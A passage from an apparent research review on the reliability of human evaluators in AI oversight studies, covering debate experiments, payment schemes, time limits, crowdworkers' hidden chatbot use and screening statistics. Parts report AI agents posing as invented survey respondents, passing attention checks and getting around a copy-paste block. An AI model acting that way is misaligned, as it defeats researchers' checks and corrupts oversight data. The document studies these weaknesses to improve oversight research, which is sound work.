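Evaluators can also bring beliefs that make them resist a correct answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited judges for their beliefs about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong and opposing views. The researchers surveyed 650 of Prolific's 39,736 eligible members, paying about $16 an hour. They shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, and ended up with 68 judges. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics, defined as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The survey cost $1,973, or about $29 for each judge.

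Profiles can be false, as the supposed twins showed, but here the researchers could compare what people had told Prolific about vaccines with what they said in the survey.

Debate's overall advantage over consultancy, about ten points, differed in size between the two groups.

| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final advantage |
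|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The study would have reported a very large benefit from debate if it had recruited only mainstream judges, and a small, statistically non-significant one if it had recruited only sceptics. The difference between the groups may be partly chance, since a direct test of whether debate's effect depended on belief was not significant either (p = 0.136). But the ten-point average describes a deliberately even mix of the two groups, and the researchers note that their judges do not represent the US population.

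All 68 judges took part in consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more experienced. Their accuracy before hearing any arguments was only about two points higher than in the consultancies, so they did not know much more about COVID-19. However, people chosen for their careful reasoning may well get more out of an argument, which could explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy.

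### Paying for verdicts

Researchers can pay evaluators for their time, for finished items or for correct verdicts. Surge paid Bowman and colleagues' participants at least $20 an hour, with nothing extra for right answers, and the researchers thought that everyone made a serious effort. Wen and colleagues paid by result. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other. The scheme for programs also took confidence into account:

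- A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%.
- "Unsure" earned $2.
- A wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at 100%.

Suppose an evaluator thinks that their verdict has a probability p of being right. Claiming 100% confidence earns, on average,

9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p,

and claiming 75% earns

4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

Full confidence pays better when 1 + 8p > 2 + 2p, or p > 1/6, where p is the probability that the evaluator's verdict is correct. Evaluators can always choose the verdict they find more likely, so p is never below 1/2. They therefore maximise their expected earnings by claiming to be certain every time, even when they are guessing.

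Wen and colleagues knew this and warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. The scheme does little harm to their main results, because an evaluator who exaggerates their confidence still gives the same verdict. But it weakens the finding that programmers approved wrong programs *confidently*, since the scheme paid them to sound confident.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that removes the incentive to exaggerate, because people earn the most, on average, by stating what they really believe. For example, a study could let evaluators state any confidence q from 50% to 100%, and pay 9 − 8(1 − q)² dollars if the verdict is right and 9 − 8q² if it is wrong. The average payment is highest when q equals p, the evaluator's real confidence in the verdict. Like Wen and colleagues' scheme, this rule pays between $1 and $9, and both schemes pay the same amounts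 to someone who claims 100%. The table shows average earnings per program.

| Belief that the verdict is right | Wen: claims 100% | Wen: claims 75% | Wen: "unsure" | Proper rule: honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | $7.50 |
| 95% | $8.60 | $3.90 | $2.00 | $8.62 |

The last column also shows that the proper rule pays little for effort, which might be a reason not to use it. An evaluator could earn $7 by answering 50% without reading the program, and doing enough work to become 95% sure would add only $1.62. Under Wen and colleagues' scheme, the same work adds $3.60 to what a guesser earns. If the study mainly needs verdicts, paying for effort may be worth the loss of honest confidence ratings.

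Payment can also change how sure evaluators need to be before they approve a program. Wen and colleagues paid the same for catching a wrong program as for approving a right one, so the best policy was to approve any program that seemed more likely right than wrong. If a study instead paid $9 for each wrong program caught, $3 for each right one approved and nothing for mistakes, the best policy would be to approve only programs that evaluators were at least 75% sure were right. The false positive rate would probably fall even if nobody became better at finding bugs.

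Researchers can score confidence with a proper scoring rule without basing pay on the score. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, coded as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than always answering 50%. The confidence scale may explain part of this, because it ran from 0 to 100 and judges who had no idea may have chosen 0, although a pure guess between true and false should be 50.

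In their Prolific experiment, Recchia and colleagues told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, on top of about £18 for roughly an hour's work. This made no significant difference to participants' accuracy or to how far they followed the model. Participants would earn the bonus if GPT-3.5, imitating their way of questioning the model, improved its accuracy on other questions by at least ten percentage points. They could not see their progress towards this target, and nobody reached it, though one person came within a fraction of a point. Because the bonus did not depend on participants giving correct verdicts, the experiment is weak evidence about whether paying for correct answers would make evaluators more accurate.

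The Upwork experiment offers a slightly better test. Freelancers in the first wave earned $17.50 per question. Those in the second wave also got $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the 48 questions, or about $500 for someone who was right 74% of the time. Accuracy without the research list was 74% in both waves, and with the list it was 72% in the first wave and 75% in the second. The bonus did not produce an obvious jump in accuracy, perhaps because most of these freelancers were already doing what they could. This is weak evidence, though, because Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to waves at random and also changed the instructions.

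### Time limits

Reading a QuALITY story takes 15 to 30 minutes, so ordinary readers could not do the task properly alone within Bowman and colleagues' five-minute limit.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used a much shorter time limit. They tested whether training a model to write maths solutions that a smaller model can check also makes the solutions easier for people to check. They asked 75 contractors, whom they called trainers, to judge solutions to school maths problems in 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. The trainers made 15,983 judgements, an average of more than 200 each. They worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue, and were paid for completing the work, whether or not their verdicts were correct. The instructions said that they might not have time to read everything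 and should guess if necessary.

When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, the trainers became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. Training against the smaller model avoided this, but the resulting model solved fewer problems.

A 45-second limit reasonably imitates the conditions of a rater who has to get through hundreds of answers in a shift. It also reveals small differences in clarity, because with unlimited time most adults could probably check school maths solutions almost perfectly, whichever model wrote them. But it penalises long solutions as well as confusing ones. The model trained only for correctness began to solve each problem in several ways, so its solutions grew longer before they became unintelligible, and some of the trainers' mistakes may simply have come from running out of time. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy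 under a time limit is only one of many measures of legibility.

A short time limit is a poor way to simulate a lack of expertise, because people who run out of time know what they have not read and could finish if they had longer. Someone who does not understand surgery may read a whole answer about it, find nothing wrong and feel reassured. Extra time may not help such a person. In the Upwork experiment, freelancers became more confident in the model's answers after about 20 minutes of online research, even when those answers were wrong.

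An error rate measured under one time limit does not show how many of the errors more time would prevent. Kirchner and colleagues ran an earlier pilot with a one-minute limit, but its ten trainers judged different solutions over a month, so it cannot show how the extra 15 seconds affected the error rate. Measuring that effect would take a study in which randomly assigned groups judge the same outputs under different limits.

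## Whether the judgement is the evaluator's own work

Careful recruitment is wasted if someone or something else does the judging. This can happen in three ways:

- An evaluator consults a chatbot. The person may still read the output, but the verdict is at least partly the chatbot's.
- An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser, runs the whole account. Nobody reads the output.
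- A hired freelancer passes the work to someone else. A person still judges, but not the one the researchers chose.

### Why oversight studies suffer more than surveys

Hidden chatbot help is a bigger problem in an oversight study than in an opinion survey, because an oversight study measures how often unaided people fail, and hidden help can raise or lower that rate. A few chatbot answers in an opinion survey mostly make the results blander. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked people how drone operators should handle their data, and the answers they suspected of coming from chatbots were longer and more alike than the rest.

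Suppose honest evaluators approve 40% of wrong outputs, and one evaluator in five secretly copies a chatbot's verdicts. If the chatbot is good at the task and approves only 10% of wrong outputs, the study will report a false positive rate of

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%.

But the chatbot may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the outputs. If the chatbot approves 80% of the wrong outputs, the study will report 48%. Researchers who don't know about the copying cannot tell whether it has raised or lowered their result.

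Language models plausibly share blind spots. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had five language models label the same items. The models' answers usually stayed correlated even after allowing for a further set of model answers. The labels were subjective, such as whether a comment was toxic, so this is only indirect evidence about shared mistakes. Evaluators who copy the same chatbot will also agree with one another. Harvey and colleagues found that many teams treat agreement as a sign of quality, so this agreement will reassure them.

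Test scores, training and the questions an evaluator has seen are recorded for an account, so if the evaluator outsources the work, these records may not describe the person doing it. A substitute may have skipped the practice items, and one person using two accounts can see the same question twice.

### From the first measurements to Westwood's agent

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave MTurk workers a text-summarisation task and estimated, from keystrokes and a text classifier, that 33–46% used a language model. Summarising is especially easy to hand to a chatbot, and the researchers did not know whether the figure would apply to other tasks. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), tested ways of discouraging workers from using models. According to *Recognising,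 Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), up to 24% of workers in that research still used a model after being asked not to.

Researchers then turned to agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that answered surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also adjusted its apparent knowledge to the role, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree but 30% as someone who had not finished high school. This is a problem for sandwiching studies, which need people of limited skill, because an agent could probably produce a believable non-expert's score on an entry test.

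Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he did not distinguish between people who get help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that remain in a panel without human help. An agent of the last kind would have to build up an account history and get past the platform's monitoring, and Westwood did not test whether one could. They also complain that he withheld his code. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. Both had also worked on the follow-up to Veselovsky's study, which they cite as proof that researchers know how to reduce chatbot use. Their distinction is still sound, and the later measurements support it.

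### Measurements published in 2026

Three studies have compared platforms, and their figures differ partly because they counted different things.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of chatbot help with written answers | 8% | 83.7% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for AI agents | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Agents, using a detector made by Prolific | 1% or less on every platform except MTurk | 11–16% |

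Xu and Malkin ran their survey in the summer of 2025 and flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting was consistent with using a chatbot. All 50 Prolific participants denied using AI, but four were flagged for their copying and pasting.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person, and 2.4% failed. They dropped some tests that had seemed promising because more than 16% of real people failed them. The rates for the other five platforms fell between those for Prolific and MTurk, from 8.6% at Verasight to 19.6% at Qualtrics. MTurk's rate matters less now because the platform stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

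Prolific paid for the third study, which recruited 5,200 people. The answers the study flagged were poor and looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language-model agents. When the researchers ran language-model agents through the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

On the better panels, agents seem to be rare, and people consulting a chatbot in another window seem to be the more likely problem. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss those people.

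Their reassurance about agents rests partly on agents costing more than they earn. An expert who knew all the tests designed an agent for them that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey when participants earned $1. Oversight studies can pay far more than that. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question. Such a study would have to rely on outsiders not knowing which tests it uses, and someone who works on it for weeks has time to find out.

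None of the three studies sampled Upwork or another freelance platform, so they are weak evidence of how often freelancers use chatbots or pass work to someone else. The evidence about such substitutes comes from survey platforms. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk accounts. He found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of their MTurk participants, but nobody on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, which may mean groups were working together.

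### What researchers do about it

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. A hundred had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 58 of those had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs. Of the hundred, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them.

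Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions, most often a warning or attention checks. When they found suspect answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them without special treatment. About 39% rejected submissions, and 30% took no action against the workers. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in this survey, which they had not been told to avoid.

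The sample is not representative because people who worry about the problem were more likely to respond. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing can still be used, but no longer as a quick way to collect data.

### Asking, blocking and watching

It is easy to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin had 50 Prolific participants agree to work without it, they flagged none for AI use, compared with four of 50 without the request, a difference that could easily be chance. The request had a clearer effect on commercial agents, which the researchers sent through the survey in February 2026. Gemini's agent refused every time. Claude's completed 17 of 30 runs without the request and none of 30 with it, and Perplexity's completed 21 without it and 7 with it.

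Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste in a study on MTurk, but they estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model. With the block in place, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. About 14% of responses arrived without keystroke data, which suggests that people had tampered with the page's code. Claude's agent got around the block in 18 of 30 runs. In an oversight study, an evaluator can photograph the screen with a phone, ask a chatbot, and enter its verdict with one click. A block like the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task will therefore stop only evaluators who make little effort to get around it.

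Typing records were the best single test in Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' study. They flagged every commercial agent that worked alone and nobody in the in-person group. However, when a person helped the agent ChatGPT Atlas, all five tests together caught only two thirds of its runs, though a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer also produces ordinary keystrokes, and a verdict given without written reasons involves no typing.

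Timing is weaker evidence. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI answers, 28 had taken unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots were, if anything, slower, with a median time of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. A strict time limit leaves less room for outside help, but it also changes the task.

### Checking who is working

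Identity checks address fake accounts. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, lists "bank-grade" identity verification and more than 50 pre-screening checks. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that platforms with low failure rates have sign-up procedures that seem to prevent people from launching large numbers of agents. But a verified person can still use a chatbot or hand the account to someone else.

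A video call at the start of a session would show that the person who passed the entry test is the one at the keyboard, but not who is there an hour later. A call that lasts the whole session can still miss a phone just out of view, and so can screen recording. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, because it invades people's privacy and can be circumvented, and they did not test it. For studies that depend on unaided work, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest a laboratory or supervised online sessions, which cost more and limit who can take part.

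Platforms also sell detection as part of their service. Prolific's check for AI-assisted answers works only on free-text questions and looks for 15 behaviours, such as switching tabs. Prolific reports a precision of 98.7%, which is the share of flagged answers that did involve AI. A second check looks for agents and covers every question. In the study that Prolific funded, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 cases, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence. In *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside the company can verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool to other researchers.

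Written reasons used to be a good test of whether someone had done the work. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, asking for them was best practice until language models could write them. Wen and colleagues dropped programmers whose practice submissions looked like ChatGPT's, but readers can misjudge this. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters missed 11 participants whom the behavioural signs had flagged and suspected six whom those signs had not. Reasons are still worth collecting, partly because typing records and Prolific's first check need a written answer, but an evaluator who takes the verdict from a chatbot and writes the reason unaided will pass both checks.

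### Scoring evaluators by how their answers depend on one another

When workers answer by clicking, there is no prose to inspect, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues looked for copying in the pattern of answers. Their method is a form of peer prediction, which scores workers without gold labels by how well their answers predict other workers' answers. Ordinary peer prediction fails if many people copy chatbots, because the copied answers predict one another well. The researchers therefore collected answers from a chatbot themselves and tested whether two workers' answers were related in ways the chatbot's answers didn't explain.

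In a study with two possible verdicts, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take all the outputs to which the researchers' chatbot gave the same verdict, for example "correct".
2. Find how often the worker and a colleague give the same verdict on the same output.
3. Find how often the worker's verdict on one output matches the colleague's verdict on a *different* output from this group.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first, then repeat for the outputs that the chatbot called wrong and take a weighted average.

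Suppose the chatbot calls 100 outputs correct. A worker who copies it approves all of them, and an honest colleague approves 70. They agree 70% of the time on the same output, and also 70% of the time on different outputs, so the copier scores zero. Now take two honest workers who each approve 70, with both approving 60 and both rejecting 20. They agree on 80% of the same outputs. On different outputs they would agree

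0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time, which gives a score of 0.22. The method rewards them for noticing the same things where the chatbot's verdict did not vary.

The method needs several people to answer each question, and it treats workers as interchangeable and questions as random draws from one pool. The researchers' chatbot must also resemble the one the cheaters used closely enough that, once its answers are accounted for, two honest people have more in common than a copier has with anyone. This held in the data when both chatbots' answers came from the same model. The method also assumes that any cheating is simple, meaning that workers copy or guess on some questions. It is not guaranteed to catch someone who judges an output properly and then blends that judgement with the chatbot's.

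Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on real labels from MTurk and Prolific, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheaters. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater (0.5 is chance). With cheaters who copied GPT-4, the method reached 0.85 on comparisons of AI answers, compared with 0.70 for the best older method. On three tasks of labelling offensive comments, it reached 0.85 to 0.94, only 0.01 to 0.02 above the best alternative. Some of the original workers scored below the average simulated cheater, perhaps because they had harder questions or were cheating too.

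The method is poorly suited to oversight studies because they often collect only one verdict per output, as Wen and colleagues mostly did, which leaves nothing to compare it with. A more serious problem is that the method assumes people know something the chatbot doesn't. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that it may reward the wrong things if models far surpass people, which is the situation oversight research is meant to prepare for. An honest evaluator who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones will score near zero, as will someone who copies a chatbot's answers. If researchers remove everyone with a low score, they may remove the people whom the model misled and then report that it misled hardly anyone.

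### Honest evaluators under suspicion

Even good tests accuse many honest people when cheating is rare. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged 6.0% of their Prolific participants. Suppose that their tests catch every agent, and that honest people online fail as often as those tested in person, 2.4% of the time. If p is the share of agents, then

p + 0.024 × (1 − p) = 0.06,

so p is about 3.7%. The other 2.3% are honest, which is nearly two in five of the people flagged. The true share could be higher still, because the difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant.

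Researchers have already raised one alarm about bots too early. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots might have entered a dataset they had collected on Prolific. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team conceded that their markers were not enough to establish the presence of bots, but maintained that the danger is real. The 45% figure in the "LLM pollution" paper also needs care. The 2025 version reported evidently AI-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions. The later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste, which people do for many reasons, including to look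 up a word.

A worker who is falsely accused can lose the payment and, on platforms that track approval rates, future work. Excluding such workers can also bias the study. A review by the research organisation NORC cites warnings that strict exclusion removes genuine people whose attention lapses. In an oversight study, those people probably approve more wrong outputs, so removing them would make oversight look better than it is.

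Researchers can limit both harms by excluding suspect answers without punishing the people who gave them. Xu and Malkin paid all participants, including those they suspected. Exclusion rules fixed before anyone looks at the verdicts cannot favour a result. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting the findings with and without the excluded answers, and readers should know if a conclusion holds only after the exclusions. Participants should also know what a study records, and WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* notes that checks on internet addresses must comply with EU data protection law.

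### Should evaluators be allowed to use AI?

Real overseers often won't work unaided, so a study that requires its evaluators to do so may measure a kind of oversight that few people will practise. A programmer who reviews a model's code, for example, can already ask another model for a second opinion. Of the 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question on acceptable use, about half described situations where some AI help would be fine, including the checking of AI drafts, and only 12% said that it never would be.

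The objection is a good reason to study assisted evaluators, but not to ignore secret assistance. If researchers don't know how many evaluators used chatbots, which ones they used, or how, the result describes neither unaided people nor any particular kind of assisted oversight. Nobody could repeat the study or say whether a better chatbot would change the outcome. Researchers should therefore assign and record assistance as a condition. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) did this for people assessing whether social science research could be reproduced. The study could not have made this comparison if the human-only teams had secretly used AI.

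In an oversight study, researchers could randomly give half of the evaluators a particular chatbot inside the study's own interface and save every conversation. Random assignment matters because evaluators who can choose when to use a chatbot will probably use it on the questions they find hardest, which would make it look harmful even if it helped. The records would also show whether evaluators had checked an answer or merely asked for a verdict. A separate condition could use a chatbot from the same family as the model under judgement, to test whether the two make the same mistakes. Researchers would still need to monitor the unaided group, whose members might be more tempted to cheat if they knew that others had been given a chatbot.

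## Screening evaluators and checking their skill

An evaluator who works alone and honestly can still be careless, misread the instructions or lack the skill to find a mistake. Researchers try to filter out such people, but the usual checks measure different things, so someone who passes one may well fail another. Screening also affects the results, because the study counts only the mistakes of evaluators who pass.

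### Care, understanding and skill

| Check | What passing it suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Credential, such as a degree or a job | The person has studied or practised the subject | Whether they can find errors in a model's output |
| Platform approval rating | Earlier clients accepted the person's work | Whether those clients looked at it closely |
| Comprehension check (a question about the instructions) | The person understands the task | Whether they can do it |
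| Attention check (an instruction hidden in an ordinary-looking question) | The person was reading carefully at that moment | Whether they still are an hour later, and whether they have any skill |
| Test on items with gold labels | The person can judge items like these | Whether they can judge harder or different ones |

The plan for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok affects American views of China, includes a typical attention check. In a question about films, participants must ignore their own taste and select "Romance" and "Science Fiction". Anyone who reads the whole question can pass, whatever their skill.

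Attention checks also measure attention inaccurately, because inattentive people sometimes pass by luck and attentive people sometimes fail by mistake. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, re-examined a 2011 survey that included four such checks. Pass rates ranged from 69% to 81%, and the correlation between any two checks was below 0.5, although all four were meant to measure the same thing.

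Requiring people to pass several checks makes the second problem worse. In another experiment that Nakamura and Imai re-analysed, participants read tips on spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% got each question right, but only 65.6% got all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6% had taken in the tips. The pass rate is lower than this because people who understood the tips can still slip. Someone who understood them and answers each question correctly 92% of the time will get all three right only 78% of the time. The estimate assumes that slips are independent, so an attentive person who gets one question wrong is no more likely to get the next one wrong.

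A more lenient rule can greatly reduce the share of people counted as inattentive. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) suggests that its checks may have been too sensitive. Counting only people who failed more than one check as inattentive would have put the figure at 26 out of 564, or 4.6%.

High approval ratings did little to guarantee good work in *Real-World Summarization*, a study of hotel summaries by Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025). The researchers hired 124 native English speakers on Prolific with approval rates above 90% and asked them to mark errors in short descriptions written by a language model. Each person judged eight real items and two with planted errors, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. Only 24% passed both checks, even though the researchers had run three pilots and offered a bonus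 for doing so that raised pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

Some of the three quarters of workers who failed were probably trying. In an earlier round, where people only had to say what kind of error a summary contained, about two thirds passed a single check. If people pass each of two checks two thirds of the time, only about 44% will pass both, and marking the exact words is harder than choosing a category. Many workers also marked too much. When experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in a long hotel description assumed that the model had made it up. Checks that use only planted errors are poor at detecting this habit, because someone who marks nearly everything will find them.

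Two people judged each item, so dropping the 76% of workers who failed would have left about 58% of the items (0.76 × 0.76) with no judgement. Schmidtová and colleagues kept the data and concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and partly subjective judgements.

### Why activity and confidence are poor substitutes

Tests with gold labels take time to prepare, but two studies from 2026 suggest that neither apparent effort nor confidence is a good guide to an evaluator's skill.

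Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. All 36 had first solved a simple list-filtering problem by hand, which confirmed that they knew basic Python. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions had warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

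Participants left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved, but hardly anyone had just accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. The researchers traced where that checking went wrong:

- In 40 cases, participants examined a risk that was specific to the task. In most of the others, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.
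- In 35 cases, they produced evidence that revealed the defect.
- In 30 cases, they understood what the evidence meant.
- In 26 cases, they then fixed the defect. Two more defects were fixed in other ways.

One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. A participant could have run it many times on ordinary charges without finding the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it immediately, because the total should have been zero. Counting the tests each person ran would not distinguish these two approaches.

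Confidence was no better as a guide. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than when they had fixed it. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but part of the extra time must have gone into making the repair.

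Self-rated skill in Python predicted success. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so studies that recruit "experienced AI users" may not get better overseers.

Evaluators in the second paper were more confident with a new display but not clearly more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft, ran three studies of twelve people each on how to display a web-browsing agent's work. In the last study, each person judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong. They used the existing display for four answers and a new one, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions,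 for the other four. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

The reported averages imply that participants approved 11 of 24 wrong answers with both the old display and the new one, a false positive rate of 46%. The small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. But their confidence in the wrong answers they approved rose from 3.6 to 4.8. The new display may have encouraged this by putting green ticks on requirements based on the agent's own account, including requirements the agent wrongly believed it had met.

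Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested only twelve people, all employees of one large technology firm, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, so the new display could have improved accuracy or reduced it. The largest estimate, a 0.85 increase in confidence in wrongly approved answers, has an interval that starts at 0.01, just above zero. The study is too small to show that the display had no effect on accuracy, but it does show that a researcher could go badly wrong by treating higher confidence as evidence of better checking.

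### What ten test items can show

Researchers can screen evaluators by testing them on items with known answers. Wen and colleagues, for example, used ten practice items to choose their evaluators, but luck plays a large part in scores on so few items.

Suppose evaluators must get at least six of ten right. Someone who guesses is as likely to be right as wrong on each item, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong verdicts. Of these, 386 contain six or more right verdicts, so a guesser passes 38% of the time. For someone who is right with probability p on each item, the chance of exactly k right verdicts out of n is

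C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the results for six to ten right verdicts gives 85% for an evaluator who is right 70% of the time.

If half of the applicants guess and the other half are right 70% of the time, then 31% of those who pass are guessers (0.38 / (0.38 + 0.85)). Researchers can reduce this share by raising the pass mark or lengthening the test.

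| Pass mark | Guessers who pass | 70% evaluators who pass | Guessers among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 38% | 85% | 31% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 12.5% |
| 24 of 40 | 13% | 94% | 12.5% |

The stricter short test and the longer test leave the same share of guessers, but the stricter one rejects most of the competent applicants, while the longer one keeps nearly all of them. However, the longer test's 40 items take two hours at three minutes per reading question, and almost seven hours at ten minutes per program.

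The share of guessers among those who pass also depends on who applies. With the six-of-ten test, it is 13% if a quarter of applicants are guessers and 57% if three quarters are. Careful recruitment can therefore achieve as much as a test four times as long. Allowing retakes lets more guessers through, since a guesser who gets two attempts, each with ten new items, passes at least once 61% of the time.

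These figures assume that all items are equally hard, but real items rarely are. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed one of the hidden defects 75% of the time and another only 8%. If applicants get different items, some will fail only because theirs were harder.

The mix of right and wrong outputs in the test matters just as much. An evaluator who approves everything will score the share of outputs that are right, and so will always pass if six of the ten are right and always fail if five are. Researchers should also count wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately, because an evaluator who scores seven could be too lenient or too strict. With only five wrong outputs, however, a single verdict changes the measured false positive rate by 20 percentage points.

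### Why screening scores overstate skill

A study that selects evaluators by their test scores should not report those scores as a measure of their skill. People pass partly through skill and partly through luck, and the luck will not carry over to the main study. A group chosen for extreme results will usually be closer to average when measured again, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

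In the example with equal numbers of guessers and 70% evaluators, those who get at least six of ten right have an average score of 72%. Their true average is much lower, because 31% of them are right only half the time:

0.31 × 50% + 0.69 × 70% ≈ 64%.

On a new set of equally hard items, the same people would therefore score about eight points lower. A researcher who took the 72% at face value might wrongly conclude that the evaluators had become tired or that the model in the main study was unusually deceptive.

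The people who fail are, on average, unlucky. Their average score is 41%, but they would score about 54% on a second test. If the researchers gave them a short training session between the two tests, it would seem to have improved their accuracy by about 13 points even if it had taught them nothing.

To estimate evaluators' skill fairly, researchers need verdicts that weren't used to select them. These can come from the main study or from a set-aside group of items with gold labels that everyone judges after selection is final. Researchers should also report the uncertainty in any single evaluator's score. For someone who gets seven of ten items right, the 95% confidence interval for true accuracy runs from about 40% to 89%.

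### Removing people who agree with the model

Wen and colleagues dropped readers who agreed blindly with the model. This was reasonable, since a person who approves everything provides no information about which answers are convincing. But the false positive rate counts approvals of wrong answers, so dropping these readers is selection on the outcome: it chooses participants by the behaviour the study is measuring. The reported false positive rate will therefore be lower than it would be among everyone they recruited.

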